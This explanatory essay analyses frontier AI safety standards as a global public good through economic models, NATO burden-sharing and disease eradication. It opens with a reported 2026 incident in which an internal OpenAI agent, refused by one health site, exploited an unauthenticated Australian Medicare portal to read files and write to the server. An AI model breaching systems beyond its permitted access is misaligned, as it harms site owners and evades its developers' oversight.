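# Frontier AI safety standards through national policies, without an international enforcing authority

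## What is to be provided, and which authority is missing

Frontier AI safety standards are requirements on how developers test, secure, release, monitor or halt the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include laws and voluntary codes. Separate governments and companies set them, and no international body can tax states to pay for safety work or force a state to adopt a standard. Yet one country's failures can do damage in others, and its precautions protect people there too. Each government therefore has some reason to leave the cost to the others, as it does with climate policy or disease control.

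An incident in June 2026 illustrates most of the problem. An AI agent (a model that carries out a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser) belonging to OpenAI, the US developer of ChatGPT, was researching medical spending when it got into non-public files on an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried to get non-public data from a national health institute, failed, and went on to the portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI, the agent found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts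 of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file to the server. This happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. The company told Australia on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where it went unnoticed for almost 36 hours.

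The damage was slight. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports the defence minister's statement that the portal held only aggregated figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Australia could have protected this one portal by closing the hole in its server, but OpenAI could have protected every website the agent might visit, in any country, by building an agent that stops when a website refuses it. The US government had the clearest authority to require this of OpenAI.

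Australia had no rules specifically for frontier developers. In April, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) had named established laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks. Seven months later, it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any of those laws, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal*. By then the government had changed course and announced standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, with a duty to report incidents rapidly and a regulator to impose fines. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, including that agencies consider a new offence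 for developers who fail to take reasonable steps against harmful conduct by their models. These are still plans, with legislation expected in 2027. Even under the new standards, a developer with no Australian customers would lose little by ignoring them, and its agents could reach the same portal.

### The good and the tools that produce it

The Australian documents define frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability. The definition also needs to include the successors that developers have built but not yet released. The agent in the Medicare case was not a public product, so a standard that applied only at release would not have covered it.

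A global public good benefits people in all countries. No country can be excluded from it, and one country's use does not leave less for others. Economists use these last two properties to classify goods of every kind. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) gives international examples. A cross-border oil reserve is a private good, because an owner can keep others out and each barrel burned is gone. Ocean fish stocks also run down with use, but it is hard to keep anyone away from them. A satellite network is a club good, because it can serve one more country at no loss to the rest, but its operators can exclude countries. A stable climate and the eradication of a disease have both properties of a public good.

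For frontier AI, the good to be provided is a low risk of severe harm. Tests, rules and research are tools for producing it and need not be public goods themselves. Chips, research money and specialists are scarce, and whoever controls them can withhold them. Knowledge does not wear out with use, but its owner can keep it secret for a time. Between 12 August and 10 September, OpenAI had a record of a weakness in an Australian server, and Australia's government did not. Governments also have motives for secrecy. Blomquist and colleagues observe that a country may keep safety tools private to preserve a technological lead, even though sharing them would make everyone safer.

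Not every AI safeguard is a global good. For example, a filter that a company turns on only for users in one country protects people in that country. The argument for international standards rests on harms that cross borders, such as intrusions into foreign computers or a loss of control over a very capable model, and it weakens as the harms become more local.

### A state above the states

Within a country, the government usually makes sure that public goods are provided. It can tax people to fund a flood barrier even if they would rather not pay, and it can fine a builder who ignores the safety code. It has the authority to do both without getting each person's agreement every time.

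States have no such authority above them. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus calls this the "Westphalian dilemma", after the peace treaty of 1648 to which he traces three principles of international law: states are sovereign, they are legally equal, and they run their internal affairs without intervention by others. A treaty therefore binds only the states that consent to it. A government that expects to gain from other countries' efforts can decline to sign, and the signatories have no court that can make it contribute. States can still cooperate under this rule, and Nordhaus counts over 200,000 treaties and actions registered with the United Nations.

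The United Nations Security Council comes closest to being an international enforcing authority, since it can order sanctions that bind all UN members. But the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based, can each veto such an order.

International bodies for AI exist, but with lesser powers. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI advises, and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance convenes governments. The Dialogue held a session on safe and trustworthy AI in July 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Inspection would go further than advising or convening. The outcome text of a session at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, covers one family of safety methods, verifiable limits on what a system may do. It concludes that methods for evaluating such limits already exist, but that there is no institution to apply them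 independently. Even if there were, another body would have to punish developers that failed inspection. Australia's plan divides these roles within one state. Its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would assess them, and the new regulator would impose the penalties. Of the two roles, only testing has an obvious international counterpart.

### Two problems that need different remedies

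How much the missing authority matters depends on what governments want. Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving its cost to others. As a simple example with invented numbers, suppose countries A and B can each adopt a strict safety standard. Adopting it costs a country 6 units in slower products and lost sales, and gives both countries 4 units of protection. If both adopt it, each gets 8 units of protection at a cost of 6, a net gain of 2. If only A adopts it, A gets 4 units at a cost of 6, a net loss of 2, while B gets 4 at no cost.

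| | B adopts the standard | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts the standard** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **A does not** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

A is better off by 2 if it does not adopt, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore end at zero, although both would prefer to adopt and get 2 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and talks alone do not resolve it, because each country still gains by breaking its promise. Blomquist and colleagues see this pattern between rival powers, where a government hesitates to spend heavily on safety while it fears that a competitor will put the same resources into offensive capabilities or economic advantage.

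This result holds only if a country's standard benefits that country less than it costs (4 against 6) but benefits the two countries together more than it costs (8 against 6). If A's own gain from its standard were 7, A would adopt it without a treaty, and B would benefit for free. Blomquist and colleagues call this a "privileged group", a term from the economist Mancur Olson, and think that great powers might be one. This is realistic, since the United States has its own hospitals and ministries to protect from badly behaved agents. We should therefore expect free-riding to lead to too little safety rather than none. In Nordhaus's model, the size of the shortfall depends on how the world economy is divided among countries.

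Countries can also face a coordination problem, in which they would all gain from a common standard but disagree about which one to adopt. Suppose that countries A and B each have their own form for reporting AI incidents. A common form would let warnings pass between them without delay, but each country would prefer its own form to be the common one.

| | B uses A's form | B uses B's form |
|---|---|---|
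| **A uses A's form** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's form** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

A and B may argue for years over which form to adopt, but once they have settled on one, neither gains by leaving. If they agree on B's form and A goes back to its own, A's payoff drops from 2 to 0. Such an agreement needs a meeting and hardly any enforcement, so a body that only convenes the parties is enough. It would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where something has to change the payoffs.

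Actual standards often involve both a coordination problem and a prisoner's dilemma. Agreeing on a reporting form is a coordination problem, but filling it in promptly and truthfully is closer to a prisoner's dilemma when the report will embarrass a domestic company. Which of the two a standard resembles also depends on whether the result is set by all countries' combined effort, by the least effort any country makes, or by the best. The economist Scott Barrett classifies global public goods on this basis.

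### Who is in a position to provide it

Real countries are not equals, unlike those in the tables. A few states, above all the United States and China, host the developers of frontier models. These states can inspect a laboratory, order a halt or prosecute before a model is released. Other states control something that developers need. Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips, the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and the European Union has a market that a large developer would be reluctant to give up. Their power is indirect, since they can withhold supplies or market access but cannot inspect a laboratory in California.

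Most countries have neither. They bear the risk, as Australia did, and can contribute mainly knowledge and the defence of their own systems. Eileen Donahoe cited the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities as examples at a New Delhi session on this question, which Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* summarises. Both are useful, but neither places any obligation on developers.

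### The public-good label and its critics

The best-known use of the label came from scientists at the September 2024 Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together Chinese and Western researchers. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' account, lists the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton among those present. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argues that states must recognise safety as a global public good because the risks are global. It calls first for national authorities that can detect and respond to AI incidents in their own jurisdictions. Those authorities would then draw up a joint contingency plan, and an international regime against catastrophically dangerous models would come later.

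The statement proposes remedies for the problems in both tables. It recommends that states make their safety frameworks comparable and recognise one another's, which is largely coordination. For compliance, it suggests that states enforce the rules on each other, for instance by making market access conditional on meeting global standards. That would change the payoffs without a world government, if the states with large markets are willing to bear the cost of closing them.

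Others have used the term "public good" for different things. Blomquist and colleagues compare the Venice text with three other documents from 2024. A Chinese report released in Shanghai treats the capacity to govern AI as the public good. The Manhattan Declaration, with 21 signatories, treats scientific understanding as the public good, and a UN advisory body includes knowledge, standards and institutional capacity. Most of these are tools, and a government can endorse all four documents without sharing its best test results.

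Blomquist and colleagues also have doubts about the label, first because it may blur responsibility. As long as people regard safety as the duty of the leading developers and their home states, it is clear where to direct complaints. It may be less clear if safety is a good that belongs to all of humanity. The definition covers only who benefits, not who should pay, and OpenAI should clearly have reported the Medicare breach sooner, however responsibility is shared. In negotiations, however, people can easily move from "everyone benefits" to "everyone owes the same", as poorer countries have seen in climate talks. Those countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries, and the UN climate convention addressed this with "common but differentiated responsibilities". Safety rules that slow poorer countries' access to AI would revive the dispute. Blomquist and colleagues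 also warn that companies may spend less on safety research if they expect to pay for it and then give away the results.

The other main caution, that some safety research also makes models more capable, is harder to answer. Techniques for seeing what happens inside a model can help an overseer catch a fault, but they can also help an engineer build a stronger system. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox" and sort the field by how easily safety work can be separated from capability. Incident-response protocols, shutdown mechanisms, access controls and many tests can be separated fairly cleanly, but research on making models pursue their developers' intended goals and improvements in reliability cannot. A government can give a rival its incident-reporting rules at little risk. It will be much slower to share a method that makes agents dependable, even though such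 a method would have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare server.

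## How much safety separate national decisions produce

Governments can usually choose how much to do for safety, while the prisoner's dilemma gives them only two options, to adopt a standard or not. They can hire ten evaluators or a hundred, and require a week or six months of testing before a release. How far a government goes depends on what it would gain and lose by taking the next step. From these gains and losses, we can work out how far a group of countries falls short when each decides alone.

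The calculation is simplest for a summation good, whose amount is the total of all countries' efforts. Published research on finding dangerous faults in models is close to a summation good, because each result helps everyone, whichever country paid for it. Some kinds of safety do not add up this way. Buchholz and Sandler's survey *Global Public Goods* (2021) lists the way countries' efforts combine as one of the properties that affect how well the world supplies a global public good.

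### Each government counts its own benefit

The economist Paul Samuelson set out the condition for the right amount of a public good in 1954. A group should keep adding to the good until the benefit of one more unit, summed over all the members, has fallen to the cost of that unit. For three countries A, B and C, this means

MB(A) + MB(B) + MB(C) = MC

where MB is the marginal benefit, the value that a country puts on one more unit, and MC is the marginal cost of supplying it. The benefits add up because all three countries enjoy the same unit.

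A government that decides alone leaves out the benefits to other countries. Country A therefore stops adding safety measures when its own marginal benefit equals the marginal cost, MB(A) = MC, which produces less safety than would be best for all the countries together. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) based their account of military alliances on this same gap in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that country A values each unit of safety at 5, B at 3 and C at 2. Supplying g units costs a country g²/2, so its marginal cost is g, which rises as it supplies more. Each country's payoff is its value per unit times the total supplied by all three, minus its own cost.

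Deciding alone, country A stops at 5 units of safety, because each further unit would cost it more than the 5 it would gain. B stops at 3 and C at 2, so the total is 10. But each unit is worth 10 to the three countries together, so Samuelson's condition requires each country to continue until its own marginal cost reaches 10. Each would then supply 10 units, for a total of 30.

| | Effort alone | Payoff alone | Effort at the optimum | Payoff at the optimum | Payoff if costs follow benefits |
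|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** (values a unit at 5) | 5 | 37.5 | 10 | 100 | 75 |
| **B** (values a unit at 3) | 3 | 25.5 | 10 | 40 | 45 |
| **C** (values a unit at 2) | 2 | 18 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| **Total** | 10 | 81 | 30 | 150 | 150 |

When countries decide separately, they produce a third of the best amount of safety, and their joint welfare is 81 instead of 150. C would still vote against the optimum, because its net benefit would fall from the 18 it gets when everyone acts alone to 10. It values the optimum's 30 units of safety at 60 but would spend 50 on its own effort. The others would have to pay C at least 8 to get its agreement. A could easily afford this, since it gains 62.5 from moving to the optimum.

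The economist Erik Lindahl suggested a rule for such payments, under which each member bears a share of the cost equal to its share of the benefit. The total cost at the optimum is 150, and A gets half of the benefits, so A should bear 75. Its own effort costs only 50, so it pays another 25, of which 20 goes to C and 5 to B. All three countries do better than they did alone, as the last column of the table shows.

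Lindahl's rule can leave some countries worse off than independent action would. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004) found that every country prefers the rule if incomes are not too unequal or if there are many countries. Otherwise, a poor country may already be enjoying so much of the good at a rich country's expense that paying even a proportionate share of the cost makes it worse off. The rule also gives each government a reason to understate how much it values safety, because the stated value determines how much it pays.

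### Extra effort that others offset

In this example C supplies 2 units whatever A does, because another unit is always worth 2 to it. More realistically, a country that already has a lot of safety would value additional safety less. Effort abroad then gives it a reason to do less at home, which economists call crowding out.

Take two equal countries, D and E, again with invented numbers. Each has an income of 12 to divide between private spending and safety, and its satisfaction is

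ln(private spending) + ln(total safety)

Because of the logarithms, each extra unit of private spending or total safety adds less than the one before. Since ln a + ln b = ln(ab), multiplying private spending by total safety ranks the outcomes the same way, and the scores below use this product. Calculus shows that D does best by contributing (12 − E's contribution)/2, and likewise for E. If both contribute 4, neither can do better by changing its contribution alone.

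| | D gives | E gives | Total safety | D's score | E's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both decide alone** | 4 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| **Optimum** | 6 | 6 | 12 | 72 | 72 |
| **D commits to 6** | 6 | 3 | 9 | 54 | 81 |
| **D commits to nothing** | 0 | 6 | 6 | 72 | 36 |
| **D hands 2 of its income to E** | 2 | 6 | 8 | 64 | 64 |

Suppose D commits to 6, its part of the optimum, and hopes E will follow. E instead cuts its contribution from 4 to 3, so total safety rises by only one unit although D added two. D is now worse off than when both decided alone, while E is even better off than it would be at the optimum.

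If D can commit to a fixed amount before E decides, its best choice is to contribute nothing. E then supplies 6 units alone, and total safety falls to 6. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Ley 1996), a survey that uses diagrams, covers this case, in which one party moves first. A government that announces early that it will not regulate may therefore be bargaining, whatever it thinks about the risk.

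D could get the same score of 72 without leaving E worse off if it promised to match every unit of safety that E supplies. Each unit of E's money would then buy two units of safety. E's best contribution would be 6 units, which D would match, bringing the total to the optimum of 12 and E's score to 72 as well. But D's promise has to be credible, and E has no court in which to enforce it.

The shortfall grows with the number of countries. With n countries like D and E, separate decisions produce a total of 12n/(n + 1), compared with an optimum of 6n. Two countries supply 8 of the optimal 12 units, but ten supply only 10.9 of the optimal 60. Adding eight countries raises the total by less than 3 because each country does less when the others do more. Buchholz and colleagues also consider underprovision particularly serious in large groups.

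Crowding out can also cancel the effect of aid on safety. If D gives 2 units of its income to E, D cuts its own contribution by 2 and E raises its contribution by 2. Total safety stays at 8, and each country still has 8 left for private spending. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved that this result holds for any number of contributors, even if their tastes differ. A grant from one government to another may therefore do nothing for safety if both already pay for the same kind of work.

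The proof requires that everyone whose income changes already contributes, and that nobody loses more than they were contributing. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) shows that larger transfers change who contributes, and therefore change the total. In the example, D stops contributing once it has handed over 4 units. If it hands over 6, E has an income of 18 and supplies 9 units alone, so total safety goes up. By the same arithmetic, general aid from a country that pays for safety to one that does not can lower the total, unless the aid comes with conditions.

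Warr's result applies directly only when there is a single public good, and governments pay for many. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality also depends on contributors ignoring their own effect on the prices of other goods. That assumption is less reasonable for a large government than for a household, because a government that hires a few hundred AI specialists pushes up their pay for every employer.

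Neutrality has some experimental support. In *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, the experimenters redistributed income within a group without warning, sometimes making incomes more equal and sometimes less. Neither change affected the group's total contribution, as the theory predicts, but individual subjects adjusted their contributions by less than it predicts.

### What makes the shortfall smaller

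The three countries in the first example are a privileged group in Olson's sense, since A would supply 5 units even if B and C did nothing. But those 5 units are only a sixth of the optimum.

A privileged group also tends to divide the burden unequally. Olson and Zeckhauser imagine two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, who can buy defence at the same constant price. Without the alliance, Big Atlantis would want 10 units and Little Atlantis 4. Once they are allies, Big Atlantis buys its 10 and Little Atlantis buys none, because it already benefits from more than the 4 it wanted. Little Atlantis now has money to spare and may spend some of it on defence, which would make the result less extreme. But the country that values the good more still pays a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefits.

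Contributions can also bring private benefits, which go only to the country that makes them. In Olson and Zeckhauser's account, Portugal raised troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola. This had nothing to do with the purposes of NATO, the western military alliance, but the troops may still have added to the alliance's strength. Olson and Zeckhauser conclude from cases like this that suspicion among allies can make an alliance stronger, because each member keeps a larger army in case it has to fight the others.

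Great danger can prevent crowding out altogether. Between 1941 and 1944, Britain maintained or increased its war effort even as the United States contributed more and more to the Allied side. A government that is frightened enough spends the resources freed by its allies' contributions on more protection.

Olson and Zeckhauser recommend two changes to countries' incentives. The first is to fix each member's percentage of the cost in advance and leave the total open. A country with a 10 per cent share then pays a tenth of the cost of every additional unit, which has the same effect as D's offer to match E. The second is for countries to merge their decisions. If B and C in the earlier example decide as one, they count a benefit of 5 per unit, and each supplies 5 units. The total rises from 10 to 15 and joint welfare from 81 to 112.5. A's payoff rises by 25, although it takes no part in the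 merger, while B and C together gain 6.5.

### The evidence from NATO

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory on the 1964 defence budgets of 14 NATO members. If large countries carry more than their share, they should spend a higher percentage of their national product on defence. The United States, with the largest economy, spent 9.0 per cent, and Luxembourg, with the smallest, spent 1.7 per cent. The pattern was weaker among the countries in between. Germany spent 5.5 per cent and Denmark 3.3, but Portugal, with the second-smallest economy, spent 7.7.

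In the 1964 figures, the rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the share it spent on defence was 0.49, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. This was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in a one-tailed test, and a different data set for 1960 gave 0.635. With only 14 countries, though, each one can change the result considerably. Leaving out Portugal raises the 1964 correlation to about 0.73, while leaving out the United States instead lowers it to about 0.36, which is not significant on the same test.

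NATO's shared infrastructure provides better evidence. Members paid for common supply depots and pipelines according to negotiated percentages, so every member bore part of the cost of each addition. Under the theory, large countries should not be overburdened by this arrangement. The correlation between a member's size and the percentage of its income spent on this infrastructure was −0.538, meaning that smaller members tended to spend a higher percentage. The same countries thus behaved differently under a different payment rule, which is hard to explain by saying that small countries are irresponsible. However, Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledge that private benefits may account for part of the difference, because the facilities stood in continental Europe and became the property of the host countries, most of which were among the smaller members.

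They also looked beyond defence and found that, among 97 members of the United Nations in 1961, countries with larger economies tended to pay a larger share of what the organisation asked of them, with a correlation of 0.404. The results for foreign aid were less clear. One data set gave a correlation of 0.77, and another, covering 12 countries, gave 0.439, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5 per cent level.

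Later researchers have not settled the matter. *Is European NATO Really Free riding* reports mixed results from tests covering the Cold War, with burden-sharing varying over time and between countries. Hillison (2009) studied NATO after it expanded and found that large members carried more of the military spending and air missions. Troop contributions depended instead on the mix of private and public benefits. New members also contributed at a higher rate than older ones, which size alone does not explain.

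A more basic problem with the defence figures is that a large state may spend more because it has interests all over the world, and it might do the same if it had no allies to protect. *The effect of alliance membership on national defense burdens, 1953–88* (Oneal and Whatley, 1996) notes that most studies find a link between economic size and defence burdens among allies, but that researchers had rarely checked for it among countries outside alliances. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether large allies spend more because smaller ones free-ride or because large states have wider ambitions. This objection applies less to the infrastructure result, because the ambitions of the United States were the same under both payment rules.

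### How well this fits frontier AI

The most doubtful assumption for AI is that every country can supply safety, since only the few states that host frontier developers can inspect them or order them to stop. If, in the three-country example, A hosts all the developers and B and C cannot produce any safety, A still supplies 5 units. The optimum is now 10, where A's marginal cost equals the three countries' combined benefit.

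The proportional shortfall is smaller than before, since A supplies half of the best amount rather than a third. This is the main reason not to assume that separate decisions will lead to disaster. The United States and China have large economies, so their own residents receive much of the benefit of restraining their developers. But if the host does too little, no other country can make up the difference. If Americans would suffer a quarter of the harm from an unsafe American model (an arbitrary figure), the US government has reason to count only 25 cents of every dollar of harm it could prevent.

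Crowding out should matter less for this kind of safety. Australia does not inspect OpenAI's laboratory, so it has no inspections to cut back when the United States begins its own. Crowding out is more likely for work that many countries can do. If the American AI safety institute tests a model thoroughly and publishes the results, a smaller institute may reasonably decide to spend its budget on something else. That is harmless, and even efficient, if it turns to tests that nobody else is running, and it matters only if the money is no longer spent on safety. Neutrality is also a poor guide to grants for countries that do no such work yet, because they have no existing work to cut back.

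Governments and developers probably also improve safety for their own benefit. A government that examines a model closely learns about threats to its own networks, and a developer whose agents behave reliably has a better product to sell. But these benefits favour work on harms that the host country or its companies would notice. A host country gains much less from making sure that a foreign ministry hears promptly about a security flaw in the ministry's server, and the Australian government waited almost a month for OpenAI's warning.

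The calculations also assume that governments know what safety is worth to them. In Olson and Zeckhauser's theory, how much a country values the good depends on its attitudes as well as its income, and the more worried of two otherwise equal allies bears more than its share. Attitudes to AI can shift quickly, as Australia's did after the Medicare portal breach, although its citizens had probably been about as exposed before it. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from governments that underestimate their own danger, and better evidence would reduce that part more than side payments would.

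The other countries could still pay the host for the part of the benefit it ignores. In the adapted example, A loses 12.5 by going from 5 units to 10, while B gains 15 and C gains 10, so B and C could together compensate A and still come out ahead. Australia is unlikely to send Washington money to regulate OpenAI, but compensation can take other forms, such as trade concessions. B and C would also have to agree on who pays. C's gain is too small to cover A's loss, but B could pay the full 12.5 and still be 2.5 better off. C therefore has good reason to wait for B to pay, since it would then gain 10 without contributing.

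## Parts of AI safety that depend on the total, the best or the weakest effort

Published research on faults in AI models adds up across countries, but other kinds of safety work do not. If three countries each hold a copy of the same dangerous model, a thief needs to steal only the least secure copy, so better security for the other two makes no difference. The way countries' efforts combine, called the aggregation rule, therefore affects which country can improve the outcome and whether others can free-ride on that country's efforts.

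### Three rules for the same efforts

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared the usual rule, in which the amount of a public good is the sum of members' contributions, with two others. For a weakest-link good, everyone gets the smallest amount that any member supplies. For a best-shot good, everyone gets the largest. His example of a weakest link was a dike around a circular island, where the lowest stretch determines how safe all the islanders are. The search for a medical breakthrough is closer to a best shot, because one success is enough for everyone.

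Suppose that countries A, B and C make efforts of 9, 8 and 3.

| | Summation | Best shot | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A gives 9, B gives 8, C gives 3** | 20 | 9 | 3 |
| **C adds 2** | 22 | 9 | 5 |
| **A adds 2** | 22 | 11 | 3 |

Two more units from either A or C raise the total. If they come from C, the minimum also rises, but a best-shot good doesn't improve. If they come from A, the maximum rises, but a weakest-link good stays at 3.

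The rule also changes what C gains by free-riding. If C contributes nothing, it still gets 17 units under summation and 9 under best shot, but none under weakest link. Hirshleifer accordingly found that separate decisions fall least short of the ideal for weakest-link goods, further short for summation goods and furthest short for best-shot goods.

Samuelson's condition helps to explain this. Take n equal countries, each with marginal benefit MB and marginal cost MC. Raising a weakest-link good by one unit requires one more unit from every country, so the total benefit is n × MB and the total cost is n × MC. The group should therefore stop where MB = MC, which is also where each country would stop by itself if it expected the others to match it. A best-shot good needs the extra unit from only one country. The group would be best off if that country continued until n × MB = MC, but the country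 stops at MB = MC. Smaller efforts by other countries add nothing.

Matching can also leave every country at a low level of effort, because a country that expects the others to stop at three units gains nothing by supplying a fourth.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had laboratory subjects contribute in sequence under each of the three rules. The results strongly confirmed the prediction that people free-ride least under weakest link and most under best shot.

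Most international problems are less clear-cut than the dike. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) describes "weaker-link" goods, for which the lowest effort matters most but higher efforts still help a little. Protection against computer viruses on a network is one example it gives. Because higher efforts still help, free-riding can return. In one of the paper's games, two players can each supply up to 2 units, at a cost of 2 per unit. If both supply 2, each has a net benefit of 4. But either can get 4.5 by cutting back to 1 unit, and the other then does best by supplying nothing. The player still supplying 1 unit ends up with a net benefit of 1, and the free-rider with 3.

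There are also "better-shot" goods, where the second-best effort is still worth having. Arce and Sandler mention the Salk and Sabin polio vaccines, both of which proved useful.

### Barrett's five classes

In *Why Cooperate?*, Scott Barrett keeps these three rules and adds two classes: mutual restraint, which requires countries not to do something, and coordination, which requires them to do the same thing. AI Impacts (2016), a project that studies the future of AI, reproduced his classification in an essay about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The table below condenses the classification.

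| Class | Example | Finance | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single best effort** | Asteroid defence | Cost-sharing if states act together | Usually easy |
| **Weakest link** | Disease eradication | Help for some countries | Hard, unless coordination is enough |
| **Aggregate effort** | Protecting the ozone layer | Rich countries help poorer ones | Hard |
| **Mutual restraint** | Bans on nuclear tests | None | Hard |
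| **Coordination** | Standards for measuring time | None | Easy once enough countries join |

When a good depends on a single best effort, enforcement is usually easy because at least one capable country wants the good enough to provide it. Jonathan Anomaly points out in *Book Review* (2009) that the world may still get too little of it, since each capable state would rather have another one pay. Mutual restraint needs no budget, but it may require a country to give up an advantage over its rivals.

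Todd Sandler (2023), in the presentation *Global Public Goods*, expects inequality between countries to help with best-shot goods, because a rich country can afford the decisive effort. But a more equal distribution of income between countries helps with weakest-link goods, since fewer countries then fall far behind.

### How the world eradicated smallpox

Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good because a country where it survives can reinfect the rest. Botswana, for example, had eliminated smallpox before it came back from South Africa.

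The World Health Organization (WHO) ran an intensified campaign against smallpox from 1967. According to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*, the campaign cost $298 million up to 1979. Countries where smallpox was endemic paid $200 million of this, and international donors paid $98 million. Smallpox had been costing the world more than $1.35 billion a year, so one year's savings were more than four times the campaign's total cost.

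Poor countries benefited mainly through lives saved, since smallpox was killing 1.5 to 2 million people a year when the eradication campaign began. Rich countries had mostly got rid of the disease but kept vaccinating in case it returned. The United States spent $92.8 million on vaccination in 1968 alone, and nine people died of complications. The country now saves as much every 26 days as it contributed to the whole campaign.

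Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, uses a model to show why a country might finish the job once others have. With a fully effective vaccine, a disease dies out in a country when the immunised share of the population reaches

1 − 1/R₀

where R₀ is the average number of people that one case infects if nobody is immune. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the threshold is five people in six. A country that reaches it while the disease still circulates abroad has to keep vaccinating. If every other country has already eliminated the disease, reaching the threshold ends the infections and the vaccination bill for good. It can therefore be worth finishing last but not first.

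In such a case, the two stable outcomes are that every country controls the disease without eliminating it, or that every country eliminates it. Governments then need only a credible assurance that the others will eliminate it too.

But coordination is not always enough. The last country to eliminate a disease ends the threat for the whole world, yet it considers only its own benefit. Vaccination abroad has also reduced its risk of importing the disease, which makes elimination less urgent. Suppose eliminating the disease would cost the last country 10 and save it 6, while saving the others 100. It would not do so unless the others paid it at least 4.

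Smallpox should have been an easy case for cooperation. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, argues that theory predicts no free-riding, either in eliminating the disease or in helping the countries that could not do so alone. The United States spent nearly as much on smallpox vaccination in 1968 as donors contributed to the entire campaign, so it could have paid the donors' whole share and still saved money.

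Yet the smallpox campaign nearly failed for lack of money. The Soviet Union had proposed eradication in 1958 and promised 25 million doses of vaccine, but in the early 1960s the programme spent only about half a million dollars a year. American support came in 1965, partly because President Johnson was looking for an initiative to mark International Cooperation Year. A year later, by a margin of two votes, WHO's members approved a budget of about $50,000 for each country that needed a programme. In the first seven years, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash.

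Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* follows Barrett in attributing part of the difficulty to free-riding among rich countries. But donors also had good reason for doubt, because WHO's malaria eradication campaign was failing. The last endemic case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

### Why polio has proved harder

The campaign against polio began in 1988 and has reduced wild poliovirus cases by more than 99 per cent. The virus remains endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Partway through 2026, Afghanistan had reported 42 cases, twice as many as in all of 2025, while Pakistan had reported 7, compared with 31 the year before (Memish and Ahmed, 2026, *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed*).

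Some of the difference is biological. A smallpox patient had an unmistakable rash, and one dose of a vaccine that needed no refrigeration protected people for at least a decade. Polio can spread without visible symptoms, and in Sudan one type of the virus circulated for more than three years before health workers detected it in 2004. The weakened virus in the oral vaccine can also change and cause outbreaks where too few children are immune. Countries therefore cannot simply stop vaccinating after the last wild case, which makes the eventual saving smaller and less certain than it was for smallpox.

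Politics has made polio harder to eradicate. Gulf News' *WHO sees ‘historic opportunity’ to end polio in Pakistan* (2026) reports WHO's view that Afghanistan and Pakistan form a single epidemiological block and must stop transmission together. The two countries' forces clashed along the border in October 2025, and insecurity there keeps vaccinators away from some children. The weakest link can also be smaller than a country. In 2004, local leaders in northern Nigeria halted vaccination because they feared the vaccine was tainted, and polio spread from there to other African countries and as far as Indonesia.

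The global polio programme is also short of money. The National's *Polio funding cuts and war threaten 40-year effort to wipe out disease* (2025) reports a 30 per cent cut in the programme's funding for 2026 and a gap of $1.7 billion up to 2029. More money would pay for vaccinators, but it would not by itself get them across a front line or persuade frightened parents to accept the vaccine.

### Sorting the parts of frontier AI safety

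Some parts of frontier AI safety depend on the total effort, some on the best effort and some on the weakest. The grouping below is approximate, and where several parts belong depends on what developers do next.

| Part of AI safety | Closest class | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Research on finding faults** | Aggregate effort | Countries keep their results secret |
| **Alignment methods** | Single best effort | Every developer has to adopt them |
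| **Security of model weights** | Weakest link | One model is far ahead of the rest |
| **Safeguards against deliberate misuse** | Weakest link | Someone openly releases an equally capable model |
| **Safeguards against accidents** | Aggregate effort | One accident could harm everyone |
| **Withholding dangerous weights** | Mutual restraint | An equally capable model is already public |
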